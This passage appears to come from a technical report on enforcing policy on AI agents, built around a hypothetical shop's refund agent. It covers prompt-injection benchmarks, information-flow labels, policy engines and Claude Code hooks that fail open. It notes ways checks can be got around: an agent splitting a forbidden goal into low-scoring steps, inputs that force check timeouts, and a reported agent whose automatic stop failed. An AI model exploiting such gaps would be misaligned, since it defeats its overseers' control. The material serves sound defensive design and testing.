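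The inputs may not be probabilities either. Five steps out of 20 is a quarter of the allowance, but nobody has shown that a quarter of such actions violate a rule. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem, because it requires many recorded paths on which people have marked the real violations. Their example software treats its scores as measures of severity. These problems disappear when every rule returns 0 or 1, because the formula then gives 1 if any rule returns 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the same as deny-overrides. An organization that uses only such rules can still take path history into account without having to justify the formula's assumptions about probability.

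A different problem is that the measure for a whole task can miss earlier violations. Kaptein and colleagues use the score at the last step, `v_T`, and ask the organisation to keep the expected total across its running tasks below a risk budget. Suppose the agent emails an order's details to a stranger at a score of 0.4, which is under the shop's threshold, and then finishes by reading another order. The rule about sending data outside returns 0 for that last step, because reading an order sends nothing. Leaving the step limit aside, the task ends with a score of 0, and the total doesn't include the earlier leak. Recording the highest score on the path would avoid this. Taken literally, the definition also counts violations that never happened, because the final score remains 1 if the decision point blocks an action that scores 1 and then ends the task.

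Kaptein and colleagues also assume that the agent isn't planning around the rules. They consider this assumption reasonable for agents of early 2026, but fragile. An agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low. They suggest simulating several steps ahead before approving the next one, but the simulation would probably need a language model, which would make the verdict less predictable.

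### Labels that travel with the data

Rules about sequences can be too blunt. If the shop banned the agent from sending emails after reading an order, it would prevent leaks but also block every refund confirmation. The shop needs to block only emails that contain data their recipients shouldn't have. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and keeping the labels attached as it moves.

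*SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which record how sensitive data is, from integrity labels, which record how far its source can be trusted. When the model reads several pieces of data, the system combines their labels into one label for the whole context. Before each tool call, it compares that label and the labels of the call's arguments with what the tool accepts. Under one rule, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls permitted flow, a call can send data out only if every recipient may read it. In the shop, the details of order 4417 would carry a label naming the customer and the staff as permitted readers. A confirmation email to the customer would pass, but an email to a stranger would fail, even if the agent had taken 30 steps since reading the details and had reworded them.

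Integrity labels are harder to use. A customer's message is untrusted, and once the model has read it, anything the model writes could reflect it, including a refund call. A strict rule that untrusted text must not influence payments would therefore block every refund a customer asks for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful. It suggests labels that measure how much of the original information an output carries, and looser restrictions on text with a verified signature.

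Another answer is to keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that one model writes a Python program that sets out which tools to call and in what order, and the other processes the untrusted data but can't change that order. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that the program runs in a special interpreter that tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before each tool call. In the shop, the planning model could write a program from the shop's instructions for handling returns, and the other model would read the customer's message and fill in the reason for the return. A malicious message could produce a false reason, but it couldn't add a step that emails the customer database to someone.

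ACS can compare labels with the clearance listed for a tool, but it doesn't track them. According to Microsoft, the host has to work out where data came from and supply the labels.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Some policies can't be enforced by any monitor of this kind, however well its rules are written. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that observe a program one step at a time and halt it if the next step would violate the policy. These mechanisms can base a decision on the program's past steps and the proposed one, but not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

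Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, which are policies requiring that some bad thing never happens. It must be possible to judge each run without comparing it with others. If a partial run violates the policy, no later step can undo the violation. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states. It starts in "no file read", which allows sending, and moves to "file read", which forbids it, once the program reads a file. The shop's blunt rule about emails after reading an order has the same structure and needs one bit of memory. Rules about single calls are safety properties too. When an organisation uses several monitors at once, an action must satisfy all of their policies, which is a theoretical counterpart of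 deny-overrides.

By contrast, "every refunded customer eventually gets a confirmation" is not a safety property. However long the agent has failed to send the email, it could still send it next, so no point on the path counts as a violation. A deadline of 24 hours would create such a point, but halting the agent at the deadline wouldn't send the email. (Schneider notes that not every safety property is enforceable by this kind of monitor.)

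Information flow fails for a different reason. Suppose the agent writes "we need a few more days" only to customers with a fraud flag. The email doesn't mention the flag, and nothing in the record of that run shows a leak. Detecting it requires comparing the email with what the agent would have written to the same customer without a flag. A monitor of a single run can't make that comparison, so it can prevent the leak only by enforcing a stricter policy, such as forbidding any email to the customer after the agent has read the flag. That policy also blocks emails that the flag didn't affect. Labels work this way, so they will block some legitimate work even if the software has no faults.

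Schneider's limit doesn't apply to tools that analyse a whole program before it runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes an agent that acts by writing programs in Haskell, whose type checker can tell from the code alone what effects a program may have. In one example, the agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from a trusted database. The function that fetches an entry returns a value of a special type, the agent has no other way to create such a value, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts nothing else. If the agent invents an entry, its program fails the check and never starts. The shop could do the same by making `issue_refund` accept only an approved-refund value that nothing but the rule check could create. For information flow, however, Zhou and colleagues still rely on labels that change as the program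 reads data.

### Norms that resist becoming rules

Many of an organisation's norms are too vague for any of these methods. Koch's *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) sets out a procedure for deciding which norms to enforce while an agent is running. The first step is to extract an objective from a standard or company policy and restate it as seven items. For the shop's refund limit, the acting party is the support agent, the action is issuing a refund, the protected resource is the shop's payment account, the condition is an amount above $100, the decision is to escalate, the evidence is a stored approval, and the accountable owner is the head of customer service.

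The next step is to judge whether the result suits a live check. Koch asks whether the harm must be prevented, whether software can observe the relevant facts before the action, whether the rule is precise, how much human judgement it needs, whether mistakes are hard to reverse, and whether the outcome leaves clear evidence. The remaining steps assign the control to a layer, such as the system's design, a live check or a later audit, and specify who keeps the evidence.

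Koch applies this to an agent that buys supplies for a company. A list of approved vendors and a requirement that a person approve purchases above €5,000 both rate high, because the vendor and the price are known before the order is placed. A requirement that the ranking of suppliers be "fair, explainable, and contestable" rates low. Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

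The shop would have the same trouble with a policy that goodwill refunds should be proportionate. It could write a rule allowing each customer two goodwill refunds a year, which a computer could enforce perfectly. But a customer who received three broken kettles would be refused a third refund, while someone who invented two complaints would be paid. The shop might then report that it enforces proportionality when it only enforces a count. Koch recommends checking whether a control preserves the meaning of the original objective or narrows it in a misleading way. The procedure is a proposal that Koch has not tested on working agents.

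### When a language model is the judge

A language model can attempt judgements that code can't, such as whether a complaint sounds genuine. But it may give a different verdict when it checks the same refund again, and a customer's persuasive message can influence both the model and the agent it checks.

Kaptein and colleagues deal with the variation by treating the judge's answer as a step on the execution path, which an ordinary rule can use as input. ACS can likewise pass a model's assessment to a rule as evidence. The shop could use this to let the judge make verdicts stricter, never looser. A rating of "suspicious" could turn an allow into an escalation, but no rating could lift the $100 limit, so a customer who fooled the judge could still get only what the written rules permit.

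The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Koch cites the *WebGuard* test, in which leading models without specialised safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Koch also cites *ToolSafe*, in which a guard that checked each step reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks by about 10%. Shi and colleagues tested three models trained to detect malicious instructions and found high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms on material unlike their training data. Some of these models are old, but the guards that Shang and colleagues tested in 2026 also let violations through.

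Alternatively, a model can write the rules in advance, so that people can read and test them before any customer is involved. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules from a description of the agent and a few examples. Its rules caught 87.26% of risky programs written by a coding agent. Many of the failures came from following the examples too closely. Asked to protect system files, the model might protect only the files it had been shown. For a household robot, 95.56% of the actions the model's rules stopped were unsafe, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the unsafe actions. (The paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which conflicts with the 70.96% figure.) One rule banned all pouring to prevent dangerous spills, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

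### What the experiments found

Rules written by people did better in the same robot experiment. Wang and colleagues gave a simulated robot hazardous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it over a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in each of ten hazard categories. With 12 handwritten rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, about pouring, covered 96 hazardous scenarios. The researchers wrote their rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result shows that rules can stop dangers people have foreseen but provides little evidence about new ones.

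Most other experiments concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent will read. The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant for banking, Slack, travel and office work. The agent tries to complete a user's task while a tool result contains instructions for a different, harmful one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used AgentDojo to compare information-flow labels with provenance rules, which set conditions on individual actions and arguments. For example, the shop might require the refund amount to come from the order record, not the customer's message. *aiAuthZ* (2026) used the banking tasks to test a gateway with a strict list of permitted payments.

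| Experiment | Model and tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, permissions written by a model | GPT-4o, all four areas | 39.9% without, 1.0% with | About the same with and without |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, labels | GPT-4o | 14.1% without, 0.6% with | 33.2% with |
| The same, provenance rules | GPT-4o | 14.1% without, 0.9% with | 62.5% with |
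| Zhou and colleagues, labels | Claude Sonnet 5, Slack, forced attacks | 26.5% without, 0% with | 67.2% without, 40.0% with |
| *aiAuthZ*, strict payment list | Two 2026 models, banking | 0% without, 0% with | 100% without, 80% with |

The rows can't be read as a ranking, because the attacks, tasks and baselines differ. The most direct comparison is between labels and provenance rules, which were tested with the same agent, attack and enforcement software. Both configurations also used a defence built into AgentDojo, which accounts for the 14.1%. Both approaches stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under provenance rules. This fits Schneider's result, which implies that labels have to forbid some harmless actions. However, provenance rules depend more on the people who write them. *SPA* points out that richer policies of this sort protect only as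 well as each tool's rule is written, whereas labels apply one principle everywhere.

Shi and colleagues obtained their 1.0% under unfavourable conditions, with a simulated user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. The policy written at the start of the task accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, lowering them to 2.5% even without later revisions. When a careful person reviewed the policy and its expansions, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few of them to check. On another benchmark, ASB, the system reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of those that remained used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled the legitimate ones. *Bounded Agents* later compared its permission system with this one, using handwritten policies for both, and reported no successful attacks on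 either.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a comparatively modest loss of completed tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested it with newer models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. With policies enforced, their own system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. They attribute the difference to CaMeL's separation of planning from data, which prevents the agent from changing its plan in response to what it reads. Slack tasks may require such changes unusually often, and a shop that handles most returns in the same way might see a smaller drop in completed tasks.

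Newer models have made the benchmark's standard attacks much less informative. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 each resisted all 105 attacks with no policy enforced. The two models in *aiAuthZ* also resisted every attack unaided, so its payment list prevented no attacks and its only effect was to block a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. That experiment had only 20 attack cases per condition, but this kind of loss is familiar. The shop would have the same problem if it allowed refunds only to cards it had refunded before.

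Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker who always fools the model. Whenever part of the agent read a planted instruction, they removed its original task and left only the attacker's text. Without policies, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 735 runs per model, but the number of completed tasks fell by 33% to 44%. Because the experiment assumes that the attacker has already fooled the model, the 42% doesn't estimate how often real attacks succeed. The assumption is plausible, though, as Zhou and colleagues note that an automated attacker built by OpenAI consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

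These tests mostly assume an honest user and a malicious third party. Shi and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. But the shop's user is a customer, who may be lying. The shop's rules would allow an $80 refund for a kettle that arrived intact, because the request is within the limit, for a recent order, and to the right card.

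## What fail-closed means when a check breaks

The rules described so far protect the shop only while the software around them works. When part of that software breaks, the enforcement point still has to release the refund or hold it. Microsoft describes both its draft policy engine and ACS as fail-closed, but this applies only to errors that the engine detects, and several common faults produce no such error.

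### Six faults under one name

The shop could run into at least six kinds of fault. It adds a fifth tool, `issue_voucher`, without writing a rule for it. The model sends a refund call without the argument that a rule tests. The decision point crashes or takes a minute to respond. Someone mistypes the name of the rules folder, so the engine starts with no rules. A $1,200 refund needs a manager's approval at three in the morning. The disk that stores the decision records fills up.

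When a rule or an argument is missing, or the rules folder is empty, the engine still runs normally, finds no matching rule and applies its default. If that default is allow, the engine permits the action in each case, so default deny matters when something breaks as well as when the rules have gaps. The table compares what fail-closed requires with what Microsoft's draft *Agent OS Policy Engine* (May 2026) specifies.

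| What goes wrong | What fail-closed requires | Microsoft's draft engine |
|---|---|---|
| No rule matches the call | Refuse it | Applies the default, which is allow unless the author changes it |
| An argument or other fact is missing | Refuse the call and report which field is missing | Treats the condition as false and moves on, with no error |
| The engine errors or times out | Refuse at a deadline set by the enforcement point, and ignore an allow that arrives late | Denies on an unhandled exception, but skips an outside rule engine that reports an error |
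| The engine has no rules loaded | Refuse every call, or refuse to start | Allows every call |
| The approver is absent | Keep holding the action, or refuse it after a deadline | Denies any call marked as needing approval |
| The layer can't write the record | Refuse before the action runs | Gives no instruction |

The draft is strict about the related case of overload. By default, the engine must reject new requests once 10 executions are running at once.

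A customer may be able to cause one of these faults deliberately, so even if some are normally rare, that is a poor guide to the risk. Suppose the fraud team's rule searches each message with a complicated text pattern, and a customer pastes in text that keeps the search running for minutes. If the layer releases the refund when the check times out, the customer can bypass the check. Microsoft asks implementers to consider this kind of attack, and it similarly argues for failing closed because an attacker can exploit a system that allows actions on error.

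### A refund limit that finds no amount

Suppose the shop raises its refund limit to $500 for the Christmas season and writes the limit in the format of Microsoft's draft:

```yaml
version: "1.0"
name: shop-refunds
rules:
  - name: block-large-refunds
    condition:
      field: amount
      operator: gt
      value: 500
    action: deny
defaults:
  action: allow
```

A developer then renames the refund tool's argument from `amount` to `total` and forgets about the rule. The model requests a $1,200 refund with `total: 1200`. The engine looks for `amount` and finds no such field. Section 5.2 of the draft requires the engine to treat the condition as false and not raise an error. No other rule matches and the shop has connected no outside rule engine, so the engine applies the default, which is to allow the request, and the customer receives $1,200.

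The only trace is the audit entry, which records the action as allow and the matching rule as null. Staff are unlikely to search for such entries unless they already suspect a problem.

The shop can write the same limit the other way round, as permission for small refunds with a default of deny:

```yaml
version: "1.0"
name: shop-refunds
rules:
  - name: allow-lookups-and-email
    condition:
      field: tool_name
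      operator: in
      value: [read_order, send_email]
    action: allow
  - name: allow-refunds-up-to-500
    condition:
      field: amount
      operator: lte
      value: 500
    action: allow
defaults:
  action: deny
```

The renamed argument still makes the refund condition false, but now the default refuses the call. It also refuses the $80 kettle refund, because the engine can't find that amount either. Customers complain and staff soon find the mistake, which is the advantage that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in fail-safe defaults. The new file is longer because `read_order` and `send_email` have no amount and need a rule of their own. `delete_record` has no rule, so it stays blocked. (As before, a rule that tests only the amount would also match other tools with that argument.)

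Changing the default to deny does not help if the limit stays in a deny rule. Suppose the shop makes that change, but allows every `issue_refund` call at priority 10 and denies amounts above 500 at priority 100. If the $1,200 amount arrives in a field called `total`, which the deny rule doesn't check, that rule doesn't match and the broad allow rule permits the refund. A missing fact leads to a refusal only if the rule that permits the action depends on that fact.

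Data of the wrong type can cause the same problem. If the model sends the amount as the text "1200" instead of a number, the draft leaves the result of the comparison up to each implementation, as long as it raises no unhandled exception. An implementation that treated the comparison as false would release the refund under the first file and refuse it under the second.

In Rego, the condition `not input.fraud_flag` is true both when the flag is false and when it is missing from the input. If the shop used this condition to allow refunds and a fraud database outage left the flag out of the input, every customer would pass. The condition `input.fraud_flag == false` avoids this because a missing flag doesn't satisfy it.

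The shop can also catch the renamed argument before any rule runs. The enforcement point would compare each call with a list of the arguments the rules expect, and refuse it if `amount` is missing or isn't a number, or if the call contains an argument it doesn't recognise. It should check the facts the adapter supplies in the same way, and refuse the call if any are missing. In the earlier example of a second $80 refund on one order, the adapter left out the first refund and the rule returned allow. If the rules had required a `refunded_so_far` field, the enforcement point would have refused the call.

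### How a default of deny gets lost

An organization that chooses default deny may not get it everywhere. When the draft engine loads several rule files as a flat list, it takes the default from the first one, so setting the default to deny in a later file has no effect.

When the files sit in nested folders, the default comes from the most specific one instead. As the previous section explained, a subfolder can't replace a deny rule of the same name from a folder above it, but it can replace the default. If the company sets a default of deny at the top and a team adds its own file without a `defaults` block, the missing block takes its standard values, which include allow. Read literally, the draft therefore lets the team cancel the company's default by omitting the block.

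Microsoft tells implementers to ignore unknown fields silently so that older software can read newer files. If the shop misspelled `defaults` as `default`, the engine would therefore skip the line that sets deny and use allow. A strict loader that rejected unknown fields would catch the mistake at start-up, but it would also reject files written for a newer version.

### When an outside rule engine fails

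Sections 14.3 and 16 of Microsoft's draft are hard to reconcile. The draft lets a company connect outside rule engines, which it calls backends, and consult them when no rule in its own files matches. Section 16 requires the engine to deny an action after any unhandled exception, and lists errors in communicating with backends as an example. But section 14.3 has the engine skip a backend that returns an error and try the next one. If they all return errors, the engine applies the default.

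When a check breaks, the verdict can depend on a coding choice that nobody would think of as policy. Suppose the shop leaves its fraud rules to a server running Open Policy Agent (OPA), the usual tool for evaluating Rego, and its own file has no rule that matches a certain refund. If the server is down and the connection code lets the exception escape, section 16 applies and the engine denies the refund. A more careful programmer would catch the exception and return a result with the format's `error` field filled in. Section 14.3 then applies, so the engine skips the backend and releases the refund under the default of allow.

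Reading section 14.3 as covering errors that a backend reports, and section 16 as covering everything else, would remove the contradiction but leave the refund unprotected. It would also fit badly with section 16's broader statement that the engine must not allow an action when it can't determine whether the action is permitted. Microsoft requires conforming software to support the backend protocol and to fail closed on all evaluation errors. Its worked examples include a backend that responds and a text pattern that breaks, but not a backend that fails.

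A default of deny is enough when there is only one backend, but it may not be with two. If the OPA server is down and a second backend confirms that support agents may issue refunds, the engine uses the second backend's answer and releases the refund without a fraud check. The shop needs a way to mark the fraud check as required, so that an error in that check blocks the refund whatever the other backend returns. The draft has no way to do this, so the shop would have to add it in the code that calls the engine.

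### Running with no rules loaded

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, written for a version of its toolkit before 4.0, acknowledges that every action passes if the engine has no rules loaded. In its example, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the rule files, and the dashboard shows the agent as "governed" although nothing restricts it. Microsoft credits the finding to an outside security test by Periculo. The toolkit does deny access when an error occurs during evaluation, so it fails open only when the rules are missing.

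Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production, in which each action needs an explicit allow rule. It also supplies a command, `agt audit`, that checks which policies the engine has loaded and detects permissive defaults. A start-up warning had been planned but not yet added. Until it is, strict mode protects better than `agt audit`, which someone has to remember to run.

The May 2026 draft requires this behaviour. If the engine has loaded no rule file, it must default to allow. The draft also lets developers give a framework adapter a list of permitted tools, and an empty list permits every tool. If the shop's software fetched that list from a database and treated a failed query as an empty result, the agent would gain access to every tool.

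One of the draft's own protections could lead to the same gap. To find the rules for an action, the engine can search the folder the action concerns and each folder above it, up to a fixed root. An attacker might supply a path outside that root to make the engine load other rules, so Microsoft requires the engine to refuse the search and return an empty list of rule files, which excludes the company's rules as well as the attacker's. In folder mode the default comes from the last file on the list, so an empty list provides no default. The draft gives no explicit result for this case. An implementer who reused the general instruction for an engine without files would allow the action.

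The toolkit's newer rule engine, ACS, improves on some of this. In version 0.3.1-beta, Microsoft specifies that any runtime failure returns deny and leaves the proposed action unaltered. The verdict carries a reason code beginning with `runtime_error:`, a prefix that policies may not use, so the shop can tell refusals caused by a fault from those its rules intended. A sudden rise in refusals caused by faults is a reason to call an engineer.

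Microsoft's overview pages for ACS do not cover what happens when the manifest attaches no rule to `pre_tool_call`, so ACS may still have the older problem. A company can test its own version by loading such a manifest and sending a refund through it.

ACS can return deny only while it is running. If the program fails to load it, or the process dies during a decision, there is no verdict to enforce, and the outcome depends on how the adapter handles the exception. In its May draft, Microsoft suggests running the decision point in a separate process so that a compromised agent can't tamper with the facts, but this adds more such failures, including lost connections. The adapter should therefore release a call only after receiving a valid allow, warn or transform verdict, and treat a missing or unreadable response as deny.

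### Claude Code hooks

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can attach hooks, usually small scripts, that run just before a tool call and can block it. A script reports its result through an exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Code 0 means success, and Claude Code then follows any decision the script printed. Code 2 blocks the call. With most other results, Claude Code treats the script as having failed and lets the call go ahead.

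Code 1 therefore lets the call go ahead, although it is the conventional Unix code for failure and the one Python returns when a script crashes. By default, the call also goes ahead if the script's path is wrong, its output is malformed, or it runs past its time limit, which is 600 seconds for most events. If the hook is a web service instead of a script, the call also goes ahead after an error response or a failed connection.

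If a hook fails and the call goes ahead, Claude Code's ordinary permission rules still apply and may deny the call or ask the user. A hook failure is therefore much less serious where those rules are strict. But people often approve a tool in the permission rules because they expect the hook to check it, so nothing else stops the call if the hook fails. Anthropic advises using the permission system rather than a hook's filter for hard limits.

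From version 2.1.295, a user can set `onFailure` to "block" on a script or web hook. A missing script, a timeout, malformed output or an exit code other than 0 or 2 then blocks the tool call. The setting does not apply to scripts that run in the background, because the call doesn't wait for them. It also doesn't treat ordinary text as a failure. If the shop's script prints "refund denied" and exits with code 0, Claude Code finds no decision in that text, and the call continues.

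On Windows computers without Git Bash, a command-line program that Claude Code uses to run scripts, certain hooks that fail can block the tool call even without the new setting. Once someone installs Git for Windows, the same hooks stop blocking on failure. A security team could test a hook on one laptop, see it fail closed and deploy it to others where it fails open. Setting `onFailure` explicitly removes the difference.

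### Callbacks in the shop's own framework

The shop uses Anthropic's Agent SDK, where a hook can be a function in the shop's own program. By default, if the function raises an error, the refund call continues to the ordinary permission rules and the shop's program receives a warning. If the function runs past its time limit, Claude Code blocks the call. So the same refund check fails open when the decision point refuses the connection immediately and fails closed when it hangs.

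Anthropic (2026) extended the `onFailure` setting to these functions on November 3. The change requires version 0.3.317 of the SDK for TypeScript or 0.2.177 for Python. If the installed copy of Claude Code doesn't support the setting, the session fails at start-up with an error. Microsoft's draft ignores unknown settings. Failing at start-up is safer, because a shop that thought it had turned on blocking would learn that it was off before any customer wrote in.

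The setting can't catch an error that the shop's own code hides. In Python, the check might look like this:

```python
async def check_refund(input_data, tool_use_id, context):
    try:
        return await ask_decision_point(input_data)
    except Exception:
        return {}
```

Claude Code treats an empty result as neither approval nor denial. If the decision point is down, the last line turns the failure into an empty result, so Claude Code detects no fault and the refund continues. Programmers often catch errors this way to keep a program running, which would be harmless in a logging function. A refund check should either let the error escape, with `on_failure="block"` set, or return an explicit denial.

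Other libraries may handle a broken check differently, even when they control the same agent. Version 0.5.1 of *claude-cli-sdk*, a client library for the Rust programming language, allows the action when a callback times out, which by default happens after 30 seconds. The stated aim is to prevent a faulty callback from blocking a session forever. A company that moved its agent from Anthropic's library to this one would therefore reverse what happens on a timeout without changing any rules.

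LangChain's callbacks are unsuitable for this purpose because the framework discards what they return, so a refund check written as a callback can't refuse the call even when it works. The shop would need a wrapper around the tool, and the wrapper's code would determine whether the call goes ahead when the check breaks.

### When nobody can approve and nothing can record

An absent approver is one of the easier cases, because the layer only has to keep holding the action. A developer can break this by adding a time limit and letting the action proceed when it expires. If the $1,200 refund goes through after an hour without an answer, the manager has an hour to object, but the refund no longer requires their consent. The shop would probably notice this only after a refund went through while the manager was asleep.

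In Microsoft's May draft, the standard check denies any tool call marked as needing human approval before it evaluates anything else. This fails closed but provides no way to approve the call, so a company has to build that step separately. For this, ACS has the escalate verdict, which Microsoft also designed to fail closed. Claude Code gained a comparable option, `denyInsteadOfPrompting`, on November 6, 2026. When turned on, it denies a call that would otherwise wait for a person, and the agent continues its turn.

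The decision record is harder to handle because part of it can be written only after the action. Before the refund, the layer can store the proposed call, the inputs and the verdict. If it can't store them because the disk is full, it can still refuse the refund before any money moves. Once the payment company has sent the $80, the layer has to store the result, and a failure at that point can't stop the refund. The shop should then hold further refunds until someone has compared the stored requests with the payment company's list.

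Microsoft's draft requires every decision to produce an audit entry, but it doesn't specify what to do if the software can't save one. A company may reasonably handle this differently for different tools. The shop could let `read_order` continue during a short logging fault, if its privacy rules permit unrecorded access, but stop `issue_refund` and `delete_record`. It should write this choice down as a rule, because otherwise the logging library's default behavior will determine whether the tools keep running.

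Checks that run after a tool have a similar difficulty. Suppose the refund succeeds and the check at `post_tool_call` crashes. ACS returns deny, so the host withholds the tool's result from the model, which may request the refund again because it has no confirmation. The layer should therefore tell the model that the refund has gone through and that only the details are missing. In the Agent SDK, the agent continues by default after such a crash, and the shop's program receives a warning. With `onFailure` set to "block", the model receives the failure as feedback, since the tool has already run. When such a check times out, Claude Code keeps the tool's result and continues. This could leak information if the result is an order containing a fraud note, but for a refund it avoids a second payment.

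### Alarms and automatic stops

Many governance layers also monitor for trouble across a series of actions, such as 30 refunds in ten minutes. Detecting a problem and stopping the agent are separate functions, so the stop can fail even when detection works. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 26 that OpenAI had disclosed an incident in which an alert fired within about 12 minutes but the expected automatic stop did not happen. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

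Companies can also mistake an alert for an automatic stop when they set up a product. OpenAI's *misalignment monitoring* describes a service that watches requests to its models. The service can block further execution for some kinds of request, such as those that carry the model's reasoning over from one call to the next. For others on the same interface, it can send an alert to an address the customer chooses, but it does not stop the conversation. It doesn't cover requests through the older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI warns that configuring an alert does not turn on automatic stopping.

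The shop can rely less on a stop signal by making permission expire. Suppose the refund service works only while it holds a short-lived credential, which the monitor renews every five minutes if all is well. If the monitor detects a problem, crashes or loses its connection, the credential expires and refunds stop within five minutes. A stop command, by contrast, has to be sent, arrive and take effect when something is already wrong. The drawback, as with any fail-closed design, is that a fault in the monitor also stops legitimate refunds.

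### Testing with deliberate faults

The documented behaviour varies so much between versions, and even between computers, that a company needs to test its own installation. It can do this by fault injection, which means breaking one part on purpose and observing what happens. The shop would introduce one fault, send a refund call through the software that normally runs the agent's tools, and confirm that the refund function did not run.

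A test of the decision point alone can confirm that the engine returns deny after an error but miss an adapter that discards that verdict or an exception handler that replaces it with an empty result. The test call should enter where the model's calls enter, and the test should be repeated for each entry point, including the batch jobs that bypassed callbacks in Microsoft's example.

The shop can cause each fault with ordinary tools:

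| Fault | How to cause it |
|---|---|
| No matching rule | Add a harmless test tool that no rule mentions, and call it |
| Missing or wrong field | Rename `amount` to `total`, then send "80" as text |
| Engine crash | Kill the decision point while the call is waiting |
| Timeout | Delay the verdict past the deadline, then let it arrive as allow |
| Backend error | Shut down the fraud server, once with an escaping exception and once with a returned error |
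| No rules loaded | Start the layer with an empty rules folder |
| Absent approver | Request $1,200 and leave the approval unanswered |
| Unwritable log | Make the log folder read-only |

These tests are better started with a small program that stands in for the model and always returns the same `issue_refund` call. A real model might not request the refund, or might send the customer a question first. The refund function then wouldn't run, and the test would appear to pass. The framework, adapter, decision point and tool code should be the production versions. The only other substitute needed is for the payment company, such as a test account that counts requests.

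That count is the best evidence of the outcome. The agent's final message might mention a refusal even though the payment went through, and a log entry with the verdict "deny" shows only what the decision point returned. Microsoft's scripted tests for Agent Hooks can't detect a host that ignores verdicts, but the payment account would register the request. The shop should wait a few minutes before reading the count, in case a retry or a late verdict releases the call.

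Most of the tests should use the $80 kettle refund, which the rules allow. If the shop tested an engine crash with a $1,200 refund, a rule that still worked might block it, and the test wouldn't show how the system handles the crash. Each test also needs a comparison run without the fault, in which the refund must go through. Otherwise, a system with a disconnected payment account would pass every test because it could never issue a refund. The renamed field needs tests with both amounts, because refusing the $80 refund shows that the fault blocks refunds, and the $1,200 refund checks for the loss that the limit exists to prevent.

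Anthropic describes a small version of this for Claude Code. The user configures a hook to run a script that doesn't exist, `check-command.js`, sets `onFailure` to "block" and asks Claude to run `ls`, a harmless command that lists files. The command goes through the real tool path, and Claude Code blocks it and gives the failed hook as the reason. Without the setting, `ls` runs, which confirms that the setting caused the block. For functions in the Agent SDK, Anthropic suggests making the function raise an error and then requesting a command.

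In both products, the tester should first approve the tool in the ordinary permission rules, because a failed hook passes the call to those rules. If they deny it, the tool doesn't run and the hook appears to have failed closed. The error message helps distinguish a real fail-closed block from a permission denial because it names the failed hook as the cause. In ACS, the `runtime_error:` code does the same.

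The shop should repeat the tests after each update to the framework, the adapter or the rules, and on every type of machine where the agent runs. The tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to include, usually one at a time. In a real outage, several parts may fail together, for example when the decision point and the log share a disk. A few combined tests are worth adding for parts that depend on the same machine or network.

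## What happens after an action is refused or held for approval

A fail-closed layer refuses an action when one of its own checks malfunctions, so faults in the checks interrupt the shop's work. How much work they interrupt depends partly on how many checks each task needs. If the shop's software called ACS at every intervention point, the kettle refund would need 18 checks: two for each of the four times the model runs, two for each of the three tool calls, and one each for start-up, the customer's message, the final reply and shutdown. A task with nine tool calls would need 42 checks.

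### The price of refusing during an outage

If a task has 40 checks, each available 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 40 work is 0.999^40, or about 96%. If each check needs three services with that availability, such as the decision point, the fraud database and the store for decision records, the task depends on 120 responses. The chance of getting them all is 0.999^120, or about 89%. At 10,000 such tasks a month, outages would interrupt about 390 of the shop's tasks in the first case and 1,130 in the second. With a fail-open layer, those tasks would continue with at least one unchecked step.

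The multiplication assumes that failures are independent, so a failure at one check doesn't make a failure at the next more likely. In practice, failures cluster during outages. A service that is down once a year for almost nine hours also has 99.9% availability, and a two-minute task usually falls either entirely inside or entirely outside that outage. Nearly 99.9% of tasks would then avoid the outage, although the rest might fail at every check. The 96% and 89% figures are therefore close to the worst case, in which no two failures hit the same task.

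Kaptein and colleagues call the component that evaluates the rules a single point of failure. They recommend redundancy, health monitoring and timeouts that default to blocking, and they consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. If two copies of the component are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both will be down only a millionth of the time. That benefit is lost when both copies load the same broken rule file.

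### Retries, cached verdicts and read-only mode

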